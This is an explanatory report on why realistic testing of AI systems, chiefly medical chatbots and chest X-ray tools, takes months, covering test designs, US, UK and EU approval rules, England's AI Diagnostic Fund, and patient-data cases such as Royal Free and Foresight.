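# Why realistic testing of AI systems is slow, and what the delay costs safety

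## What counts as a realistic test of an AI system?

Before an AI system's general release, its makers and outside researchers can test it in two broad ways. In an artificial test, they use set questions, simulated users or invented cases, or run the system in a sealed replica of the place where it will work. In a realistic test, they try it with the users, data, equipment or networks it would encounter in use. An artificial test can take a few hours, but a realistic one often takes months because people have to approve it, supply the data and take responsibility for any harm. This delay reduces safety, since faults that nobody could look for in time may be discovered only after release. Rushing a realistic test can also harm the people taking part.

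Tests of an AI system can be more or less realistic. Take a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them what to do. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies by training on vast amounts of text.

### From exam questions to real patients

The easiest test to run is an exam, in which the system responds to prepared questions or cases. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes one for ChatGPT Health, the health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers at the New York hospital group wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways, for instance by changing the patient's race or adding someone who played the symptoms down, which made 960 exchanges. An exam can include rare emergencies without waiting for them to happen, and it puts no patient at risk. It also needs hardly any permission.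 *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system in a Japanese university hospital. Its evaluation used public question sets, hospital documents and synthetic data, so it fell outside the national rules on ethics review. But an exam doesn't involve a real patient, and Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that whoever writes such a case has already done much of the triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care.

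In a test with simulated patients, an actor or a second language model plays the sick person, and the chatbot has to choose its own questions. Google's medical chatbot AMIE did about as well as primary care doctors in this kind of test, and better in some respects. But an actor works from a script and is not frightened, and the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* found that neither standard benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted how chatbots failed with human participants.

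Testing a model on past patient records replaces invented cases with real ones. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* gave seven language models the details of 39,375 people who had come to a university emergency department. That is a real mix of cases, and far more of them than actors could play. But a record holds only what a clinician wrote down, the model cannot ask the patient questions, and nobody learns what would have happened if a doctor had taken the model's advice. For this reason, *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, which compared a model's choices with doctors' choices across 493 admissions, warns against reading its favourable result as evidence of patient safety. Because the treatment is over, the test cannot harm the patients' health, though it can harm their privacy.

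In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system runs on live data while researchers hide its output from everyone who makes decisions. Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts length of stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* covers six months and 1,052 admissions. This method tests the system on current patients and equipment, again at a risk mainly to privacy. It doesn't show how people react to the output, so it is hard to use for a chatbot, which relies on exchanges with users. A hospital could have the chatbot draft answers to incoming messages and show them only to researchers, but then nobody would answer the chatbot's questions.

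In a supervised pilot, an AI system's output reaches a few people at a time while someone monitors it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports one such pilot. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a Boston clinic typed their symptoms to the AI system, AMIE, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A doctor followed every conversation over a video link and was told to intervene if a patient seemed in danger, became distressed, asked to stop or risked clinical harm. The team paused after the first ten patients to read everything. AMIE also drew up a treatment plan for each patient, but the researchers withheld it from patients and their doctors.

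No supervisor had to stop a conversation. Three made remarks to the patient, one of them to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as still to come. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases and ranked it first in 55. These are good results for a narrow group. The clinic left out patients who were pregnant or had mental health complaints, people whose primary language was not English and anyone who had only a phone. There was no comparison group, and a doctor listened in on every conversation, which doesn't happen when people use a chatbot at home. Once testing reaches a pilot, bad advice can also injure someone.

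A randomised trial adds a comparison group and lets chance decide who gets the system, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the system. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to use a chatbot alone, use it with staff help or go without it before seeing a specialist. Consultations took 3.14 minutes after the chatbot and 4.41 minutes without it. The main outcomes were consultation length, ease of communication and coordination of care, not recovery. Specialists rated coordination far higher with the chatbot's report, but the report they got for the comparison group gave only the patient's age and sex. A trial can put patients in either group at risk, since those who go without the system lose out if it helps. A trial need not be slow. For *Conversational Medical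 AI* (2024), researchers randomised 926 cases in three weeks because they worked inside a medical advice service that was already running, with physicians supervising.

The final kind of test is limited release, in which a developer opens the system to a small share of ordinary users. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends such rollouts with close monitoring and with stopping criteria set in advance. Only limited release reveals how people use the system unsupervised, such as when they ignore the warnings or ask about a child though the system was designed for adults. Without a comparison group, though, it is hard to separate the system's effects from other influences, and some of the people it harms may not know they were part of a test.

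Permission becomes harder to get at two points along this path, when a test first uses real records and when it first involves real people. The silent trial falls between the two. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, an American hospital's ethics committee can usually fast-track a silent trial, but must also decide whether the system is legally a medical device, a classification that brings further oversight. The permission a project needs depends on how it is classified as well as on its risk. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes an American health organisation's pilot of software that writes up clinicians' notes, which needed no ethics review because the organisation classed it as quality improvement rather than research.

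### False assurance and false alarm

Realistic tests are worth the trouble because easier ones can give false assurance, meaning results that make a system look safer or more useful than it proves in use. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an unusually clear case. A model read ultrasound scans of infants with swollen kidneys and predicted which infants would need surgery. On old scans held back from training, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In a silent trial on new patients from August to December 2020, it scored 0.50 and flagged every kidney as obstructed.

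The team first suspected the patients, who were younger than before and had a different balance of left and right kidneys, but correcting for that hardly changed the score. The main cause was that the old scans were JPEG files and the new ones were PNGs. Once the team saved the new scans as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 on a second batch of new patients. No children were harmed, because no clinician had seen the predictions. A few dozen new scans would probably have exposed the fault, so in this case having live data at all mattered more than having five months of it.

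A false alarm is the opposite error, a result that makes a system look more dangerous or less useful than it is. The Mount Sinai exam may have produced one with its main finding, that ChatGPT Health failed to send 52% of emergencies to hospital. Fraile Navarro and colleagues trace that figure to 33 wrong answers out of 64, on four written cases with 16 variants each. The chatbot also had to pick a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. When Fraile Navarro's team gave five other models their own version of an asthma emergency, three of the models chose the right letter in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts, but each recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in sentences.

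Their second experiment disagreed, so the matter is not settled. On the original cases, free answers did slightly worse overall than the exam format, 78.7% against 81.8%. On the four emergencies, six models fell short in 17% of lettered answers and 50% of free ones. Every free answer that fell short still told the patient to get care the same day, which the graders scored as the option for care within 24 to 48 hours. The 52% is therefore not a stable measure of danger, but the replication does not show that the chatbots are safe, and it did not include ChatGPT Health itself.

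Even a well-built test can prove that an AI system can do something, but not that it can't, because a failure may only mean that the tester asked badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Their best example is a security test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the examples of a common software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try again.

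Small trials can miss rare harms to patients. If no emergencies occur in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence. Larger trials lower that limit but never to zero. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients in Kenya to test a tool that advises clinicians. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After statistical adjustment, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. They found no sign that the tool had hurt anyone, but they warn against taking this as proof of safety, because detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

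### Where the time goes

A realistic test takes time to run. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers hospital tools that predict when a patient will get worse, reports an average of 4.4 months for silent evaluations and 10.1 months for small trials. Three other requirements, which mostly don't apply to exams, add to that time.

Authorisation is the permission testers must have before they start. It may come from a regulator, an ethics committee, the host institution or the owner of the system under test. Brodeur and colleagues needed an ethics committee's approval and each patient's written consent. Testers of driverless cars need permission to use the road. Testers of an AI agent, meaning a language model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal on its own, need consent from the owner of the computers it will act on.

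Data protection rules govern who may see and move personal information. Many of the strongest models run on their makers' servers, so testing one on real records can mean sending those records out of the hospital. *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models* avoided this by testing smaller models on site with 30 cases. In Boston, staff removed identifying details from every AMIE transcript by hand, and a colleague checked the result before anything went to Google.

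An ethics committee's approval of a test doesn't settle liability, meaning who pays and who faces a court if the test hurts someone. If a chatbot tells a patient who is struggling to breathe to wait until morning, the hospital, the supervising doctor and the developer each have grounds to blame the others. A careful hospital will therefore want a written agreement on liability, backed by insurance, before any patient uses the chatbot.

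Many delays have practical causes. Recruitment in Boston was so slow that the researchers doubled the payment to patients from 25 to 50 dollars. AMIE had no link to the clinic's records system, so staff emailed the transcripts to doctors, who had no chance to read them in 16 of 60 surveyed visits. A labour union's concerns held up the note-writing software, and contracts and old computer systems delay other projects. A regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator supervises a trial under agreed and sometimes relaxed rules, may speed up approval, but it won't help recruit patients or replace a records system.

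### Before release and after it

A trial informs the decision to release a system, and monitoring catches what goes wrong or changes once people depend on it. Neither can replace the other, partly because the system keeps changing. Harada (2026) observes in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel* that vendors host many of the models that patients talk to and may alter them without the hospital noticing. A system can even change during a trial. After 50 conversations, AMIE had become so slow that the researchers switched it to a smaller, faster model, so the 100 patients did not all talk to the same one. Monitoring is also less proven than trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the research, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adjust and retire their models in practice.

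Many consumer products reach the public with no required field trial. In the United States, a government centre tests leading models before release, but under agreements that the OECD, an intergovernmental body, describes as voluntary. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a ten-member network of government institutes still treats testing a whole product in realistic surroundings, rather than the model inside it, as an open question. Adam Mahdi of the Oxford Internet Institute called in a University of Oxford statement (2026) for chatbots to be tested with real users, much as medicines are tested in clinical trials.

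To reach 100 people, AMIE needed a committee's approval, signed consent and a doctor watching every conversation. ChatGPT Health faced none of these requirements. OpenAI described it as not "intended for diagnosis or treatment", as Healthcare Brew (2026) reported, and within weeks of the launch said it had about 40 million users a day. The first independent safety evaluation was an exam, and it appeared on 23 February 2026, after the launch.

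## What must be approved before AI is tried on patients?

Researchers who want to try an AI system on patients may need three approvals. An ethics committee has to agree that the study is fair to the people in it and that the risks are worth taking. If the system legally counts as a medical device, the national device regulator may also have to allow the study. Each hospital then has to agree to install the system on its computers and fit it into its routines. Regulators in the United States, the UK and the European Union mostly work to limits of one to two months, but hospitals have no such limit. In a programme to put AI into chest imaging in England, purchasing and hospital approvals took much longer than a regulator's review normally does.

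### Ethics boards and the FDA

In the United States, two sets of federal rules can require a study to be reviewed by an ethics committee, called an institutional review board. The Common Rule, which governs research on people in general, does not cover studies that use only de-identified data, meaning records without names or other identifying details. The rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have no such exception. According to *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, guidance from the National Institutes of Health that uses the federal government's new term for AI, a team that analyses patient data to predict who will develop a disease needs a board's review even if nobody could tell whose data they are. The team needs this review while the model is still being trained, long before it is used on patients.

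The FDA's device rules apply only if the software is a medical device, which depends on what its maker intends it for. Software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease can be a device, while software for billing, appointments or general fitness is not. Congress also exempted some programs that advise clinicians, under four conditions. The program must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment, it must work with medical information, its recommendations must go to a health professional, and that professional must be able to check the reasons for them. A program that reads chest X-rays isn't exempt because it analyses images, and a chatbot that advises patients about their symptoms isn't exempt because its advice doesn't go to a professional. Because the maker's stated purpose still matters, OpenAI's description of ChatGPT Health as not intended for diagnosis or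 treatment may carry legal weight.

The FDA reissued its guidance on this boundary in 2026. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (Clinical Leader, 2026), the company Univo IRB argues that ethics boards must now examine makers' claims more closely, above all where a hurried clinician may simply follow the software's recommendation. Univo IRB sells ethics review, so it has an interest in boards doing more of it.

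A study of an unapproved device generally needs an investigational device exemption, which permits the use of the device on people for research only. How the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the study) gets one depends on the risk. Under the FDA's *IDE Approval Process*, a device poses significant risk if it could seriously endanger a participant's health, safety or welfare, and devices that matter greatly for diagnosis or treatment can fall into this group. For a significant-risk device, the sponsor needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics board, and can apply to both at once so that the reviews overlap. The application to the FDA counts as approved 30 days after the agency receives it, unless the agency has told the sponsor otherwise. The FDA can refuse, for instance because the study is scientifically unsound or the consent form is inadequate.

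If a device does not pose significant risk, the sponsor needs the ethics board's approval but does not have to apply to the FDA. The sponsor must still obtain informed consent, monitor the study, keep records and refrain from promoting the device. The board also checks the sponsor's judgement of the risk, and if it disagrees, the sponsor has five working days to tell the FDA. A study that qualifies for this lighter procedure may still pose more than minimal risk, which in research ethics means roughly the risk of everyday life. Stanford IRB's *Medical Devices* warns against confusing minimal risk with non-significant risk.

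The same chatbot could pose a significant risk in one trial but not in another, depending on how researchers design them. If patients act on its advice alone, a wrong answer could keep someone with a heart attack at home, and a board would have good reason to call the risk significant. If a doctor sees every patient anyway, as in the Boston trial of AMIE, the case for the lighter procedure is stronger.

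Some studies need no exemption. Under eCFR's *§ 812.2 Applicability*, the regulation leaves out devices already on the market when researchers use them for their labelled purpose, and certain non-invasive diagnostic devices if doctors confirm each diagnosis by an established method. The second exception could cover some silent trials, because doctors in those trials diagnose patients in the usual way.

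Makers of chatbots have so far been unable to use the exception for marketed devices. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, but apparently none that uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or produces images. In March 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to RecovryAI's generative application for patients. The designation gives the company closer contact with the agency and priority in review, but not permission to sell the application.

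Federal rules set no deadline for ethics board reviews. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, report that boards often struggle to keep pace with AI systems that developers keep changing, which leads to delays and gaps in protection. They propose reviewing a project in three stages, each with its own approval. In the first, the system learns from existing data, and the board looks mainly at the data and the science. In the second, people examine the system's output but don't act on it, and the board checks that the output cannot enter patients' records or affect their treatment. In the third, the output influences real decisions, and the board's review is strictest.

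This scheme would spare early projects a review designed for risky ones. At least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it, and reviewers who used it reported feeling more confident. That is weak evidence that it works, because more confident reviewers may not review projects faster or spot dangers better.

Some hospitals have added another layer of review. *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy* describes a study of software that converses with epilepsy patients, for which the University of Pennsylvania's health system set up an AI governance committee to advise its ethics board. The committee adds expertise in computing and information security that an ethics board may lack. The health system has since made the committee permanent, so later AI projects there may also have to pass its review.

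### The UK and the European Union

The UK's device regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Under its guidance (MHRA, 2026), the agency confirms within five days that an application from Great Britain is complete, then has 60 days to decide whether to object. The 60 days keep running while it waits for further information, even over Christmas. Applicants can therefore count on an answer, but they have to respond quickly, because the agency may object if documents arrive too late to assess. They can then correct the problem and resubmit for a fee.

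The agency seems to keep to its time limit. MHRA's *UK medical device testing hits record high*, a press release of February 2026, reports an average of 51 days for approvals in 2025 and no missed deadline since September 2023. The agency approved 17% more studies in 2025 than in 2024, and AI devices were among the growing fields. The average covers every kind of device, including brain stimulators, so approval for AI studies may take more or less time. The average approval time for clinical trials, a separate category that mainly covers medicines, fell from 91 days to 41, according to MHRA's *UK clinical trial approval times twice as fast with AI and reforms* (2025).

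Many AI studies never go to the MHRA. A device that meets the legal requirements for sale carries a conformity mark, and under separate guidance from MHRA (2026), researchers don't have to notify the agency if the mark covers the purpose they are studying. A hospital can therefore try a marked X-ray tool for the purpose its mark covers without notifying the MHRA.

A study that needs the MHRA's agreement also needs an opinion from an independent research ethics committee. According to the NHS's *Determining whether a clinical investigation is needed for medical devices*, approval by the Health Research Authority, which oversees research in the health service, takes about 40 days. Even if this approval and the MHRA's review ran one after the other, they would take little more than three months.

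The EU's Medical Device Regulation sets its own time limits, which also apply in Northern Ireland. There the MHRA has ten days to validate an application and then 45 days to decide, or 65 if it consults experts. Unlike in Great Britain, it can pause the time limit, but only for its first request for information. The regulation's Article 70 allows a study of a lower-risk, non-invasive device to start as soon as the authority has validated the application, unless national law differs or an ethics committee has refused. Much diagnostic software could qualify, but software whose errors might cause death is in the highest risk class and must wait for a decision.

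### England's chest-imaging programme

A hospital can decline to take part in a study even if a regulator and an ethics committee have allowed it. In England, hospitals belong to NHS trusts, public bodies that make many of their own decisions about software. Before a trust switches on an AI tool, its staff write down how the tool could harm patients and how they will prevent that harm, and a clinical safety officer reviews the list. Information governance staff check how the tool handles patients' data, usually through a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the privacy risks. The trust also needs written procedures for using the tool.

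The AI Diagnostic Fund gives an idea of how long this takes. NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, launched the fund in July 2023 with £21 million for AI tools at 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts. The trusts worked in 12 regional imaging networks, each of which chose a tool for its members. Nearly all the networks chose software that checks chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer and other conditions. In most networks, the software could also move urgent scans up the queue. Staff had to read each scan themselves before they looked at the AI's findings.

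Before they could bid, suppliers had to pass a national check covering the MHRA's device requirements, data protection law and a cybersecurity standard. The delays that followed therefore came from choosing, buying and installing the tools, not from device approval.

*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of ten of the networks between March and September 2024. The researchers looked most closely at three networks and at two trusts in each. They drew on 51 interviews with staff and suppliers, 57 observations of meetings and training sessions, and 166 documents.

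NHS England had expected contracts by November 2023 and the first use on patients in December. The three networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied closely signed between four and ten months late:

| Network | Contract signed | Months late | AI went live | Months from contract to first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2024 | 4 | September to December 2024 | 6 |
| B | May 2024 | 6 | July to December 2024 | 2 |
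| C | September 2024 | 10 | January 2025 | 4 |

Across the whole programme, 24 of the 66 trusts were using their tools by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. The other 23 trusts still had no working tool a year and a half after the planned start, according to Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025).

The programme ran late partly because its plan allowed only five months from the launch of the fund to the first patient. Its timetable also doesn't translate directly to a trial, because the programme was buying finished products and a research team testing one company's tool would not have to run a competition among suppliers. The time between contract and use is a better guide for such a team. In these three networks, it ranged from two to nine months, depending on the trust.

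### Why it ran late

Interviews can identify the causes of a delay, but not how many months each one added. Purchasing was slow from the start. Each network received four to nine bids and had to find radiologists, IT specialists and other staff to score them. Some scorers doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and some complained of too much technical paperwork. Of the 16 suppliers that bid, only two won. Every network then heard from losing bidders. Some wanted feedback for next time, while others disputed the result, alleged bias or brought legal challenges.

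The networks could choose a tool, but they had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. In some networks, one trust signed a contract and the rest agreed to adopt it, while in other networks every trust completed its own. Ramsay and colleagues found that these arrangements held up preparations by several weeks, which can't explain most of a delay of four to ten months.

The trusts' internal approvals came next. Each trust had its own committees and forms, and many would not or could not process a document in another format, so project teams had to rewrite the same material for each trust. Some committees met rarely, so a finished application could wait for the next meeting. One trust avoided the wait when its clinical safety officer assessed the list of hazards during an extended project meeting.

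Installing the software also took time. A chest X-ray tool has to exchange images and results with the systems that store scans and organise radiologists' work. Trusts had bought those systems from different companies, so engineers often had to repeat the job at every trust. One network had already given all its trusts the same systems and had to do much of the work only once. Another used the programme to move its trusts onto a shared system, which may help with future tools but delayed this one. Teams also tested the software on old scans, and some ran a silent trial before the tool went live.

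Staff did most of this on top of their usual work, partly during a busy winter. Trusts with a dedicated project manager found it easier. In other trusts, IT specialists or even clinicians managed the project, and their inexperience sometimes delayed the start, according to Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the evaluators. Trusts also had to supply figures on their existing service before the programme released funds. Seven networks struggled to do this quickly, often because the figures were in separate computer systems.

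The evaluators also needed approval from each participating trust for the second phase of their study, planned for January to December 2025 (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*). By September they had all the approvals and had started to collect data. They needed these approvals even though they planned only to interview people, watch meetings and analyse records, which carries far less risk than trying a new tool on patients.

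### What the tools achieved

The second phase produced mixed results. Where the researchers could measure it, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the scans that proved highly suspicious for cancer. Costs fell slightly, and patients' health improved by a negligible amount. After the AI was introduced, some trusts called more people back for further tests and others called fewer. Nuffield Trust's interviewees could not say why. One was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to measure what the tools did.

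A separate randomised trial tested the main promise of prioritisation, that patients with cancer would be diagnosed sooner. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* describes the trial, known as *LungIMPACT*, which involved 97,731 chest X-rays, before exclusions, at five English trusts. The AI was available throughout, and the researchers randomly chose the days on which it could reorder the queue. Radiologists reported on some X-rays sooner on those days, but the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. The report was only one step towards a diagnosis, and patients still had to wait for the scans and appointments that followed.

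This result makes it less likely that many patients missed an early diagnosis because of the programme's delays. It doesn't rule out other losses, since the trial did not test whether radiologists miss fewer cancers with AI.

The months of paperwork also look less worthwhile as a result. The networks considered clinical effectiveness when they scored bids, but they judged it largely from documents, and the trial's results came in March 2026, when most of the 66 trusts already had the tools. Three months later the government promised £20 million to extend them to every trust in England by 2029. The early data behind that decision, reported in Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026), measure how quickly radiologists analyse scans, not how soon patients receive a diagnosis.

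### One review or sixty-six?

One reason to let every hospital review a tool is that hospitals differ. A regulator can't see how a tool will behave on each hospital's equipment, and even a small difference can matter. The kidney-scan model, for example, failed because the image format changed. Staffing and capacity also vary. The evaluators in England saw better results at trusts without a serious shortage of CT scanning, the usual next step after a suspicious X-ray.

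Local reviewers also found a hazard that a national review could easily have missed. At one site, untrained staff could have used the AI because access to the imaging system was not set for each person. The trust decided to keep a formal log of who had completed the training, but recognised that this would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

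Hospitals are also accountable for harm to patients. Senior clinicians in the English programme asked who would be responsible if a condition went undetected, and their training did not resolve the question. Eto and colleagues warn that a hospital that builds its own system may also become its legal manufacturer, which would add to the burden. Because a hospital may have to compensate an injured patient, it can reasonably insist on inspecting the tool first.

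This practice also exists outside England. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a clinic in Singapore that put a chest X-ray tool through local validation and institutional review even though the national regulator had already approved it. In Taiwan, the ethics committees of three hospitals each approved the same trial of AI eye screening. The trial's protocol, *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Screening for Patients With Diabetic Retinopathy and Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, classes the software as a non-significant risk, and nobody will use its output for diagnosis.

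But much of the repeated work in England had little to do with local conditions. A program that tends to overlook small tumours behind the heart will do so in every hospital, and 66 safety officers are unlikely to discover more about that than one well-informed national team. Rewriting a hazard list to fit another trust's template protects nobody, and it takes up the time of the few people who understand both the software and the clinic. They could otherwise check the installation or watch for errors once the software is in use. Even after all this review, the trusts were not well prepared to notice harm, because few could measure the tools' effects.

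It would therefore be better to divide the approval work by subject. One body could examine what is the same everywhere, such as the software's accuracy, its cybersecurity and its known hazards, while each hospital checks its own equipment, staffing and training. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) leans towards this approach. It suggests shared templates, named contacts and clear timelines for local approvals, and says that buying tools nationally might help by letting the networks concentrate on installing them. These proposals are based on what staff said had delayed them. The programme had no group of trusts with a single national approval, so it can't show how much time one would save or which local faults it would miss.

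National purchasing would also concentrate risk. One trust in the programme had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt. Under a single national contract, a bankruptcy like that could leave every hospital without its tool at once.

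## Why is it hard to test on real personal data?

Hospitals collect records to treat patients, and testing software on those records is a new use that needs its own legal justification. This applies even to a silent trial that harms no one's health, because privacy law protects people from uses of their information that they never agreed to or expected. In 2017 the UK's privacy regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving Google DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' details to test an app. In 2025 NHS England paused work on a model trained on the records of 57 million people, and more than a year later the project had not resumed.

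### What a silent trial needs in law

The European Union's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has its own version. Both cover personal data, meaning information about anyone who can be identified. Anonymous records are exempt, but replacing names with codes makes records anonymous only if nobody could reasonably trace them to a person.

The GDPR requires anyone who uses personal data to have a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a task in the public interest. It also forbids the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or scientific research with safeguards. A hospital that runs a silent trial has to meet both requirements.

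Testing on personal data must also respect purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation which collects data for one purpose may not later use them for an incompatible one. Research with proper safeguards usually counts as compatible, but that doesn't help if the hospital or government promised stricter limits on use when it obtained the data.

An organisation must write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk. A large trial on health records will nearly always need one. Staff have to justify the data they want and explain how they will reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, the organisation has to consult the regulator, which has eight weeks to reply and can take six more.

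Doctors also have a duty of confidentiality, which is separate from data protection law. In England, staff can assume that patients agree to have their information shared for their own treatment, known as direct care, so a hospital laboratory doesn't ask permission to read the name on a blood sample. Most other uses of identifiable records need the patient's explicit consent, a specific law or special approval. For research, the Health Research Authority can give that approval after advice from a confidentiality committee.

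A silent trial is hard to classify under this scheme. Because its predictions are hidden, they can neither harm nor improve anyone's treatment. This makes the trial medically safe but weakens the argument that it is direct care.

American rules are more permissive in some respects. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital use its records for treatment and for improving its own services without asking patients. But research usually needs each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. The board can grant a waiver only if it finds that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the study could not feasibly go ahead without one.

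HIPAA's privacy rule doesn't cover de-identified records. A hospital can de-identify records by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, small-area addresses and nearly all dates, or by having an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. De-identification makes it easier to test a model on old records. It is less useful for a silent trial, because researchers need dates to check whether a prediction came true. They can keep the dates if they sign an agreement that restricts how they use the data, but the records still count as protected health information.

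### Streams at the Royal Free

Streams was a phone app that alerted clinicians to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that shows up in blood tests. DeepMind built it for the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London. The app applied a standard NHS formula rather than machine learning, but a test of an AI system would have raised the same legal questions.

In September 2015, the trust signed an agreement for DeepMind to process about 1.6 million partial patient records. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, they identified people who had come for treatment over the previous five years. DeepMind used the records for clinical safety testing, checking that the app showed the right results for the right patients before clinicians relied on it.

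The trust argued that this was direct care, so patients had implicitly agreed to it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, rejected the argument in July 2017. Patients had not been adequately told that the trust would use their data in a test, according to the ICO announcement republished in Wired-Gov's *Royal Free* (2017). A summary in NHFT Libraries Daily Health News (2017) adds that the ICO ruled this way largely because testing continued after the trust had handed over the data.

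Supplying identifiable records for testing was therefore unlawful, because it had no valid legal basis and patients were not properly told. Someone who had come to the emergency department with a broken wrist in 2012 had no reason to expect that a technology company would use their record to test a kidney app. The ICO also doubted that a safety test needed so many records. It did not rule that hospitals may never test software on patient data or that Streams itself was unlawful.

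The penalty was mild. The trust signed an undertaking to correct the faults, and Streams could keep using the data. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* doubts that the regulator could have imposed a fine, because the law at the time allowed fines only for breaches likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

The trust could have run the test lawfully. It could have started with invented patients or anonymous records, which would have exposed many basic faults. It could then have worked out how many real records the remaining checks needed, and obtained either patients' consent or special approval to use confidential information without it. It also needed to tell patients about the test, limit by contract what DeepMind could do, and assess the privacy risks before it sent anything. The Royal Free finished its assessment only after DeepMind had received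 data. These steps would have delayed the test, though using fewer records would have made them easier.

### The Foresight pause

Foresight is a generative model that learns from the order of events in patients' records, much as a language model learns from text, and predicts what will happen next. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a closed computer system from which results can leave only after staff have checked them. The project thus avoided the main fault in the Streams test, where a company received identifiable records for a test that patients knew nothing about.

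The difficulty was an earlier promise about how some of the records would be used. NHS England had collected these records from general practitioners (GPs), or family doctors, during the pandemic, and the government's order allowed them to be used only for Covid-19 purposes. NHS England records that the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) backed the collection in April 2020 as a response to Covid-19.

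The project's entry in a public register, HDR UK's *CCU078*, describes a model of patients' histories across the pandemic. But Chris Tomlinson, one of the lead researchers, told The Independent that the team was also testing whether Foresight could predict death within a year and the onset of more than 1,000 conditions. This could arguably count as Covid research, because the pandemic disrupted the care of people with almost every disease, but under such a broad definition the promise to GPs would have ruled out very little.

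The two doctors' bodies said in June 2025 that they had not known about this use of the data. They asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), NHS England replied that it had a data-sharing agreement with the researchers, that a group representing GPs had reviewed the agreement, and that only approved researchers could see the data. It still paused the project while its data protection officer investigated.

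The project was still paused in July 2026, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The ICO has not published a full account of its findings, and in September 2025 it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England in response to a request (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

The most detailed account of what happened comes from medConfidential, a privacy campaign group opposed to the project. Its *The Adolescent Health Study* says the ICO accepted that Foresight was a Covid project but found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. It also says the ICO held NHS England responsible for the data, rather than Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the institute that led the wider research programme. Readers can't check the finding or the reasons for it without the ICO's own report, and the public record doesn't establish that Foresight was unlawful.

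The researchers described their work in a preprint in August 2026. By the time of the pause, they had trained several versions of the model and started to measure its accuracy, but they had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. The pause protected a promise to patients, but it stopped a nearly finished test before any results were released, so other researchers can't tell whether Foresight predicts well or whether it does worse for some groups of patients.

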